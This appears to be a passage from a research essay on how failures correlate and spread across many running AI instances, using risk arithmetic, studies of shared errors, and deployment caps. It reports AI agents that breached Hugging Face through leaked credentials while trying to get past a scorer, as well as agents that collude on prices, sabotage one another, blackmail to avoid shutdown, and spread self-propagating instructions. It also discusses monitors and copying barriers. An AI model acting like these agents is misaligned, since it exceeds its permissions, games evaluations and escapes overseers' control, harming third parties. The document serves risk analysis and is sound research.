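The copies still work on separate tasks, each with its own documents. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies given identical text can do different things. The copies' failures could therefore be almost unrelated, or almost always happen together.

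### A thousand instances

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 instances of a dangerous model, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing during the year. This rate is unrealistically high for a catastrophe, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

If the instances fail independently, about ten of them will fail. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 per cent. The chance that 500 do is negligible.

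Now suppose that a single cause determines whether all the copies fail, such as a news report that triggers the model to stop behaving well. There is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of failures is still ten, but there can never be exactly ten.

| Type of harm | Independent failures | All-or-nothing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure costs $1 million | $10 million expected | $10 million expected |
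| One failure causes a catastrophe | 99.996% chance | 1% chance |
| A catastrophe needs 500 failures | practically zero | 1% chance |

If each failure adds the same amount of harm, correlation between failures doesn't change the expected harm. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, correlation lowers the risk, because the failures bunch together in fewer cases and the extra ones do no further damage. If a catastrophe requires many instances to fail together, correlation raises the risk.

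Safety measures are a common example of the last case, since a disaster may require all of them to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10 per cent, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

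Even when the average harm stays the same, a developer or insurer may care whether failures happen together. If failures were independent, an insurer covering the 1,000 instances for $1 million each could set aside $20 million and almost always have enough. If the instances all failed together or not at all, it would face a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion bill. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this kind of exposure "accumulation risk". One of its examples is a single court ruling that makes many AI companies and their customers liable at once.

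Correlation also changes what a smaller deployment achieves. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risks are:

| Instances running | Independent failures | All-or-nothing failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

The risk in the last column is low, but the developer can reduce it only by switching off every instance. But if the catastrophe needs 500 failures, cutting the deployment to 100 instances removes the risk. With the same correlation, whether deploying a small share helps can therefore depend on how many failures the catastrophe needs.

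### Partly correlated failures

Most real cases will lie between the two extremes. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two instances, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. The spread in the number of failures then depends on r. Each instance contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of instances adds another rp(1 − p). The total is

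variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. For 1,000 instances with a 1 per cent failure rate, it is about 3 failures when r is 0 and about 32 when r is 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10, because 1,000 instances form so many pairs.

Correlation also makes experience with many copies less informative. For estimating a failure rate, n instances with correlation r provide about as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. At r = 0.1, 1,000 instances are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A developer who has run 1,000 copies for a year without trouble may therefore have learned much less than if the copies were independent.

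Knowing r is still not enough to work out the risk of a catastrophe. Consider two invented models, both with ten expected failures and a correlation of 0.1:

- The first has a 9.2 per cent chance of meeting a trigger, and each instance then has a 10.9 per cent chance of failing. Without the trigger, none fails.
- The second has a 0.1 per cent chance that every instance fails. Otherwise, each fails independently at a rate of 0.9 per cent.

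The chance of at least one failure is 9.2 per cent for the first model and 99.99 per cent for the second. The chance of 500 failures is practically zero for the first and 0.1 per cent for the second. A developer would need to know what makes the copies fail together and how many of them it affects.

### A shared goal does not rule out a split

Manski's argument for splitting can hold even if every copy of an AI has the same unknown goal. In his x-pox example, everyone on the same treatment lives or dies together, and splitting people between the two treatments still ensures that some survive.

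Manski compares this to an investor who doesn't know whether stocks or bonds will do better. An investor who buys some of each is sure to put some money in the worse one, but not all of it. For a developer, the two investments are the old model and the new one. If the new model gives all its clients the same ruinous advice, their losses are perfectly correlated, but releasing it to a tenth of the developer's clients still ruins only a tenth of them.

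Manski's result fails under interaction, where one person's treatment affects other people. Interaction is easy to confuse with correlation because both can produce many losses at once. Airbags from a faulty batch may all fail for the same reason, which is correlation, but drivers with other airbags are no less safe. When a factory pollutes a river, there is interaction because people who never bought its products suffer too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly distinguishes common exposure from contagion for banks that run many agents on one model.

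A catastrophe that one instance can cause for everyone involves interaction even if the instances fail independently. It would also harm customers who kept the old model, and a second failure would add no further harm. The proportional formula therefore fails even without correlation, though correlation still affects how large the risk is and how it changes with the share deployed.

The comparison with investing also shows why running more copies of one model does not protect against a dangerous goal. An investor who is unsure about a company does not reduce the risk by buying more of its shares. Buying shares in a second company might help, if the two are unlikely to fail together.

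### What could set off many copies at once

A model may behave well in most situations and badly in a few. If its copies all meet one of those few situations, they could fail together without exchanging any messages.

Anderson argues that this kind of failure could be widespread when many agents share an environment, such as an AI company's main code repository or a popular website. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it could do the same to the others. He considers this less dangerous than a group of agents with a coordinated secret plan, but thinks AI companies underestimate it. A developer could correctly show that its model has no constant dangerous goal and still miss this risk.

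Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests more ways this could happen. Someone could alter the instructions that every copy receives, or tamper with the servers that run the model. AI systems could also affect other copies by leaving text in shared code or on the internet. The post gives the example of Grok, the xAI chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler".

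Anderson's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks shows that misbehaviour can be highly correlated across instances. Many of OpenAI's agents joined in, but they were using a shared message board, so the attack cannot show how many would have done the same if each had faced the situation separately.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset and varied the share of AI traders from zero to 100 per cent. The other traders bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had good information, a larger share of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value.

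The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the asset's estimated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The average pricing error now rose steeply with the AI share. With only AI traders, it was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Each additional AI trader pushed the price in the same wrong direction, so their mistakes did not cancel out.

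This is one of the few experiments that measure harm directly against the share of AI systems in use. But the market was very simple and had no well-informed people who could profit by correcting the price. The AI traders also received instructions in the comments, so the experiment is better evidence about shared misinformation than about dangerous goals.

Other evidence suggests that many copies would resist a common trigger. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers put 16 examples of a narrow kind of bad behaviour into a model's prompt and then asked about something unrelated. Between 1 and 24 per cent of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. If 1,000 instances received such a prompt and each answered once, roughly 10 to 240 would give misaligned answers. That could be enough for a catastrophe that a single instance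 can start, but too few for one that requires half of them.

Models also misbehave in only a small fraction of runs in many ordinary tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent is one example. But a low average rate does not show that copies fail independently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs. Any of these patterns could produce that average:

| Pattern of misbehaviour | Correlation between copies in the same situation |
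|---|---|
| 5% of the time in every situation | 0 |
| Half the time in one situation out of ten | 0.47 |
| Every time in one situation out of 20 | 1 |

Testers can tell these patterns apart by running each task many times and checking whether failures cluster in a few tasks. An average across all tasks does not show the difference.

Mythos 5's behavior can depend heavily on the situation. It overstepped in only about a fifth of its runs in the July test, but once an attack was under way, it almost never stopped on its own. Copies acted differently when their histories differed, and nearly all copies restarted from the same point in an attack did the same thing.

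Low rates are also little comfort if a model is hiding a dangerous goal, because its copies might all wait for the same opportunity.

### Do different models fail separately?

A company could use several models instead of one, hoping they do not share the same flaws. Engineers tried the same idea with ordinary software long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the majority will rarely be wrong.

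Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the mistakes were unrelated. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system without discussing the work with one another. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases. All 27 gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed.

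At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures involved programs by students from both universities, so similar teaching on one campus doesn't explain them.

Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one program specification. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

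*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. The 48 programs that passed a first check failed together in 429 out of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was drawing the wrong circle around three points. Using agents from different makers helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases in 65 per cent of pairs from the same coding tool and 55 per cent of pairs from different tools.

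Correlation reduced the benefit of having several programs, but voting still helped. A single program failed in 387 cases on average, and a group of three that went with the majority failed in 131.

A larger study found that mixing models improves majority voting more than mixing prompts does. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs from one model gave 24 per cent of the benefit it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and groups that mixed models got 44 per cent. Mixing prompts raised the figure only from 42 to 44 per cent. Failures were more correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed, which is worrying for anyone relying on a second model in an emergency.

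Models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers to exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would give 33 per cent. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

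The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Exams often include one especially tempting wrong answer, and two unrelated students might both choose it. But Kim and colleagues also found that some pairs of models agreed much more than others. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

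The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Still, the result shows how similar models can produce a harm that occurs only when many separate decisions go the same way.

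It is unclear whether progress will make models more alike. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more similarly and that coming from the same company had no significant effect on similarity, but they compared only seven models. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The results may differ because strong models avoid the simple programming mistakes that weaker models share, but give more similar answers to exam questions.

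All of this evidence concerns mistakes, but a dangerous goal is a different kind of flaw. Two models could share many factual errors and have different goals, or share a goal and few errors. Companies train their models in similar ways, which could give the models similar goals. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from across the industry misbehaved, including by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Buying from a second company may therefore not provide much protection against a dangerous goal.

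Even if two models' goals were unrelated, using both would not always be safer. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a company gives half its work to each instead of all of it to one:

| | One model | Two models, unrelated goals | Two models, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model is dangerous | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Chance that all models in use are dangerous | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
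| Expected share of work done by a dangerous model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When harm is proportional to the share deployed, average harm is the same in every column, though a company with two models is less likely to lose everything. Adding a second model with an unrelated goal nearly doubles the risk of a catastrophe if one dangerous model is enough to cause it, but cuts the risk to a tenth if both models must be dangerous.

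A second model is therefore more useful for checking the first one's work than for doing half of it. Anderson recommends always monitoring AI agents with a different model, ideally one from a different model family. An attack would then have to get past a monitor that may not share the agent's goal. If the monitor were a copy of the agent's model, whatever set off the agent might affect the monitor too.

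It is very hard to measure how much a different monitor reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures are extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that separate programs fail independently. Suppose an agent and its monitor each fail once in a million uses. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a trillion uses. But if the monitor fails in a tenth of the cases where the agent does, both fail together once in ten million uses, 100,000 times as often. A developer would need tens of millions of realistic trials to see even a few such failures.

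## Spread and joint action among running instances

Copies of a model can fail together without communicating, because they share weights and may encounter the same trigger. Many instances also exchange messages, edit the same files and read one another's notes, so they can affect one another's behaviour. Harm can then grow faster than the number of instances, because bad behaviour may spread from one instance to the next and a group may do things that no member could do alone.

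### How spread depends on numbers

A group of n instances has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A thousand instances form 499,500 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so running a tenth as many instances leaves about a hundredth of the pairs. If bad behaviour could pass between any two instances equally easily, a small deployment would be much safer than if harm were proportional to the share deployed.

How far the behaviour spreads depends on how many others each affected instance passes it to. Suppose an affected instance meets one in 500 of the others before its task ends, and passes the behaviour on in one meeting out of ten. With n instances running, each affected instance then affects about n/5,000 others. As with R for escaped copies, the spread can take hold only when this number is above 1, which here requires more than about 5,000 instances.

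If the behaviour does take hold, an instance stays unaffected only if none of the affected ones passes it on. The fraction that ends up affected, f, therefore satisfies

f = 1 − e^(−nf/5,000)

| Instances running | Others affected by each one | Total affected, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 19,600 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 8,000 |
| 7,500 | 1.5 | 4,400 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | about 2 |

The first three rows assume that the spread does not die out early by chance. Cutting the deployment from 20,000 instances to 2,000 reduces the number affected from nearly all 20,000 to about two.

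The example assumes that an instance meets more of the others when more are running, as on a message board they all read. If instances work in separate teams of six, shutting down nine teams out of ten changes nothing inside the remaining teams, and the number affected falls only to a tenth. A behaviour can also spread when contacts are sparse. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a 1993 proof by Ellison that an inferior strategy can spread quickly through a population whose members interact only with their neighbours.

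### Harms that need a minimum number

Some harms require several instances to act together. Price-fixing is a simple example, because a seller who refuses to join can undercut the rest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight AI agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. If half the sellers had been people determined to compete, the agents could not have kept prices up.

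Let k be the smallest number of instances that can bring about a given harm, and let a be the chance that any one instance joins in. If the instances decide independently, the harm curve is the chance that at least k of the n = zN instances join:

h(z) = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) aʲ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j instances out of n. When k is 1, this is the at-least-one formula again. With larger values of k, it becomes a threshold curve. The table shows the chance of harm for an invented deployment of up to 2,000 instances, each with a 1 per cent chance of joining:

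| Share deployed | Average number joining | Harm needs 1 instance | Harm needs 10 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | almost 100% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 99.996% | 54% |
| 25% | 5 | 99.3% | 3% |
| 10% | 2 | 87% | 0.004% |

Deploying only a tenth as many instances barely reduces the risk if one instance is enough to cause the harm, but almost removes it if the harm takes ten. When the average number joining, na, is well below 1, the chance of a harm that takes k instances is roughly (na)ᵏ/k!. Halving the share deployed therefore divides the risk by about 2ᵏ, which is about 1,000 for k = 10.

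A cap below k does better still. If only nine instances are running, a harm that needs ten cannot happen, even if all nine try to cause it. The developer does not have to estimate a or know how strongly the instances' choices are correlated. The cap still works if either all the instances join or none do, in which case the curve is a step, with no harm below k and the full harm from k upwards.

The developer has to know k, though, and k may change. One instance of a better model might do what used to take ten, and an instance that can start helpers counts for more than one. Instances may also not need to run at the same time. If each can leave notes for the next, a cap on how many run at once does not limit how many contribute in total. And if a harm needs 1,000 instances, two companies that each stop at 600 could still run enough between them.

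The cap would fail if an instance escaped, because it covers only the instances that the developer controls. If one escaped copy led to two, and each of those to two more, the tenth generation alone would have more than 1,000 members, even if the developer kept its own deployment at nine instances. Preventing a harm with a high threshold therefore depends on the barriers to copying.

### The attack on Hugging Face

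The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of AI agents acting together without permission. It grew out of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

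Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

Agents had already found a way to communicate during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note requesting it in a software store that many agents shared. Others found the notes and added their own. By 4 July, the agents' activity was heavy enough to crash the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and then resumed testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the leaders handling the crash did not understand the significance of the message board.

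On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board to get ideas from the other agents. Two METR investigators, working with Redwood Research's chief scientist, found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages three hours after the first message, and 76 agents had posted 1,953 after six hours.

The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their effort on the board trying to get past this check. OpenAI was not using the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

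About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many more agents joined the board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. It and others were looking for a way into the company's private data, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their current work to join in. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own commands there.

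The agents had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure by early 12 July. OpenAI counts 41 server processes on which they ran commands and four private code repositories they downloaded. Then, at about 01:30, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. METR does not know why, though it suspects an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

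In total, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had taken part in the attack.

The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of their motives. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An agent could have several reasons.) Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One concluded "We should continue" after noting that others were doing it.

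A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes some that judged the attack unethical and left the board alone. Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR believes that the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even in a very long run. One concerned the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run was over, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their runs ended, although this could have made them fail their own tasks. Here k was two, because one agent had to finish and another had to be running to read the result.

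Other agents volunteered for experiments that might end their runs. In one case, an agent tried to force its computer to reset and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. The group could therefore learn from a failure that would have ended the work of an agent acting alone.

The group was also often badly organised. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Some agents overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause. The group would have found it much harder to cause a harm that required hundreds of agents to carry out a precise plan than to mount an attack in which many could try different things and share whatever worked.

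### Would a tenth of the agents have done a tenth of the harm?

Nobody has repeated the test with a tenth of the agents, so the incident shows the harm at only one scale, not how harm changes with scale. Participation also varied widely between groups of agents. About 6 per cent of the agents used the board if OpenAI launched 20,000, or about 2.4 per cent if it launched 50,000. Nearly 60 per cent of those users joined the attack. METR found 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part.

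Anderson cautions that the last figure may be weaker evidence of spread than it looks, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have joined readily because of what they were already doing, not because the board changed them. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had harder tasks or did more reasoning. So a, the chance that an instance joins, depended on its task, its budget and what the others had already discovered.

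For the same reason, the surge after each new batch is weak evidence. More agents were running, but by then the board also contained more that they could use, including working credentials.

The role of individual discoveries gives a better clue to the effect of scale. One agent found the credentials, and the rest could use them. Suppose that each agent has a chance g of finding a way into a system. If agents keep their discoveries to themselves, the average number that get in is ng. If they share them, one discovery lets everybody in, and the average becomes

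n[1 − (1 − g)ⁿ]

With g at one in 1,000, the two cases compare like this:

| Agents | Average number that get in, without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 10 | almost 10,000 |

Without sharing, cutting the number of agents tenfold always cuts the number of intruders tenfold. With sharing, going from 1,000 agents to 100 reduces the average number of intruders 66-fold, because the smaller group will probably never find the way in. Going from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces it only 16-fold, and above 10,000 the relation is close to proportional. Harm may level off at a much smaller number of intruders, since ten can steal a database as thoroughly as 10,000.

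I would guess that OpenAI's agents would still have formed a board if only a tenth as many had been running. Agents had set one up during training, and METR found another that began about five hours before the main one. I am much less sure whether the smaller group would have got into Hugging Face, because that depended on a handful of discoveries.

Other changes might have helped more than running fewer agents. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Leaving them out might have prevented most of the activity while keeping over three quarters of the test. Different instructions and software might also have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software set-up that it uses for customers, and the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym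 fell more than 100-fold.

### How far the incident generalises

The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and never meant to release. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. The usual safeguards were off, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The participation rates are therefore not reliable estimates for a public release.

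More than one model has behaved this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, though it was running with reduced safeguards. As Anderson notes, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. They used accounts that other instances had created. OpenAI thinks its agents learned to seek one another out partly because it trains them to work in teams. Other developers have the same commercial reasons to train for teamwork.

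The data also have gaps. METR estimates that its records cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI supplied the records and found most of them by searching for agents that used the board, so METR's analysis leaves out the many thousands of agents that never used it. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential details, including some about how it trained the main model.

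The investigators had six days to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The count of about 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it matches the result of a simple text search, but the tallies of motives are much less reliable.

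### Do teams of agents achieve more?

Anthropic ran a more controlled comparison, in which a team of 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They had a shared forum, reviewed one another's findings and could divide the work as they liked. Other agents worked separately, each searching an assigned part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21.

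The team had also processed about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. When Anthropic counted only the places both methods covered, they found about as many flaws for the same number of tokens. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so its results grew in proportion to its work. This is evidence against the idea that cooperation always makes harm grow faster than the number of agents.

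Working together changed which flaws the agents found. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the team's members built their own tools and specialised. For an attacker who needs one particular flaw, a team that searches differently may be more useful than a comparison of totals would show.

Agents in larger teams can also interfere with one another's work. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game, the fraction of proposed changes accepted into the shared code fell as the groups grew, steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the comparison, both shared code and got most of its changes accepted, though all the models' games were bad.

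In another experiment, three agents had to translate the same program into three different languages, and none knew at first about the other two. Each assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. With the older models, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never reached a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. If later models keep getting better at making truces, groups of agents that would once have been broken up by conflict may cooperate long enough to do serious harm.

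Anderson thinks real attacks gain more from teamwork among agents than Anthropic's search for flaws did. A flaw usually sits in one piece of code, where a single agent can find it, but an attack often combines weaknesses in different places. One agent's discovery can then help another know what to look for. Many agents working in parallel can also do more before the defenders respond. The attack on Hugging Face fits this account, since different agents supplied the credentials and the first commands on the servers.

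Large numbers of agents can cause harm even without cooperating. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A few agents doing the same might have caused no trouble. This is also threshold harm, but the threshold depends on the system's capacity rather than on a plan.

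### How easily does behaviour pass between agents?

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. An AI model wrote candidate messages, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model then wrote variations of the most successful ones. Some messages promoted a harmless cause, such as whale welfare. Others called for AI supremacy or told agents to delete a user's files.

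In one setting, agents met in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. The researchers followed ideas through as many as ten such meetings. If each meeting passes an idea on with a certain probability, the idea can keep spreading only if the number of meetings per agent exceeds 1 divided by that probability. Agents that had saved an idea in the file containing their standing instructions passed it on 55 per cent of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on 17 per cent of the time and would need about six.

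These rates are high, but they come from messages bred to spread. They also varied greatly with the model and the message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every message that told it to take an action and pass the instruction on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones. Ideas also changed as they spread. One began as a call for AI supremacy and ended up as little more than advice to keep some files in order. When messages had to travel through a simulated social network instead, the same method produced none that spread successfully.

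A short warning in an agent's instructions gave it nearly complete immunity. Some agents with the warning persuaded the affected agent to delete the message. Suppose each agent meets five others and passes an idea on half the time, so it affects 2.5 of them on average. If 60 per cent of agents have a warning that always works, that number falls to 1, and if more than 60 per cent have it, the idea dies out. The developer gets this protection without shutting down any instances. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas are a "real but currently limited risk".

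Their experiments may understate how readily ideas spread through useful posts. Agents on OpenAI's message board read posts that helped them with tasks they were stuck on, which gave them a much better reason to pay attention than an appeal on behalf of whales would. A warning against self-spreading ideas might not make an agent ignore a useful tip from another agent.

Influence can also pass between agents without being visible in their messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to favour a number, such as 613, that happened to make the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Each agent then talked to the next. The later agents also became more likely to choose lions, even though the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned lions. In a similar test, the numbers made later agents less truthful.

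A filter that looks for suspicious words would miss this. But the effect weakened towards the normal rate at each step, so it would not grow by itself along a chain. The link between a number and an animal also differs between models, which gives a developer another reason to mix them. Weckbecker and colleagues used two small models from 2024, and the strength of the effect could be quite different in current ones.

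More connections do not always mean more spread. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) planted a bias in one agent of a network and found that dense connections limited how far it travelled. An agent that hears from many unbiased agents may give less weight to the biased one. A bias at the centre of a network also had far more influence than one at the edge. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to spread when agents weigh what several others tell them.

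Spread may not have a sharp threshold either. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports an experiment in which the similarity among neutral agents' arguments rose smoothly with the number of biased agents in the group. *Contagion Networks* (2026), however, describes abrupt shifts as pervasive in such systems. The findings may differ because a bias that only affects an agent's arguments can build up gradually, whereas one that makes each agent recruit others has a critical point.

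### Risk reports and spread after release

Companies usually judge a model's motives by testing it before they deploy it. Redwood Research argues that a model could pass these tests with largely harmless motives and acquire dangerous ones in use. A rare situation might set off one instance, whose behaviour then spreads to others. The model would not need to deceive its testers, since there might be nothing for them to find. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for a model to become consistently dangerous in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models available at the time of writing.

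An instance with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to spread that goal to other instances, because success is more likely if more of them work towards it. An instance whose only goal is to finish its own task has less reason to recruit others, although OpenAI's agents did so when they got stuck.

Redwood Research reviewed five companies' reports on their models and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this risk. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos Preview did not usually show the care and strategic skill needed to get around the company's monitoring. Redwood largely agrees, but expects this limitation to disappear soon. It also objects that the report leaves the risk out of its overall risk assessment.

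A company could reply that earlier models showed no sign of such spread and that the next one is only slightly more capable. According to the post, this is reasonable only if the new deployment closely resembles the old ones, and greater capability is what would make spread possible. The company could also reply that clumsy early attempts would reveal the problem. But an instance might not try without a good opportunity, so the first attempt could come when it has a real chance of success.

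Anderson thinks companies underestimate failures shared by many instances, and he applies this criticism to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. He found the report generally thoughtful and its assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but he expects many of its arguments to stop holding as models become more capable, especially if they get more training in teamwork.

If Redwood Research is right, the failure rate p can rise with the number of instances that read one another's work, so a model that is safe in a deployment of 1,000 instances might become dangerous in a deployment of a million. The at-least-one formula uses the same p at every share, so it would overstate the risk of the small deployment, understate the risk of the large one, or both. Tests on single instances could not reveal the difference, however many the developer ran.

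## The best share under each harm curve, and raising it in stages

One-off catastrophes, copying and joint action change the shape of the harm curve in different ways, so they change how much of a model's use a cautious developer should allow. In the running example, a full release brings a benefit of 1 if the model's goals are safe and a loss of 9 if they are dangerous. A minimax-regret planner releases a tenth, but only if harm is proportional to the share released. The same method gives a share for other curves.

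Let B = 1 be that benefit and H = 9 that loss. At share z, the regret is B(1 − z) if the model is safe and H × h(z) if it is dangerous, assuming that a dangerous model does no good to offset the harm. The best share is again the one that makes the two equal:

B(1 − z) = H × h(z)

If harm jumps at some share, the two regrets may never be equal. In the examples below, the best share is just below that point, or zero if the jump comes with the first instance. As before, pN is the expected number of instances that would start a catastrophe at full deployment.

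| Harm curve | h(z) | Best share | Largest regret | Loss if a dangerous model gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | z | 10% | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Saturating, pN = 10 | 1 − e^(−10z) | 1.16% | 0.988 | 5.7 |
| Saturating, pN = 1,000 | 1 − e^(−1,000z) | 0.012% | 0.9999 | 9 |
| Full harm from the first instance | 1 for any z above 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
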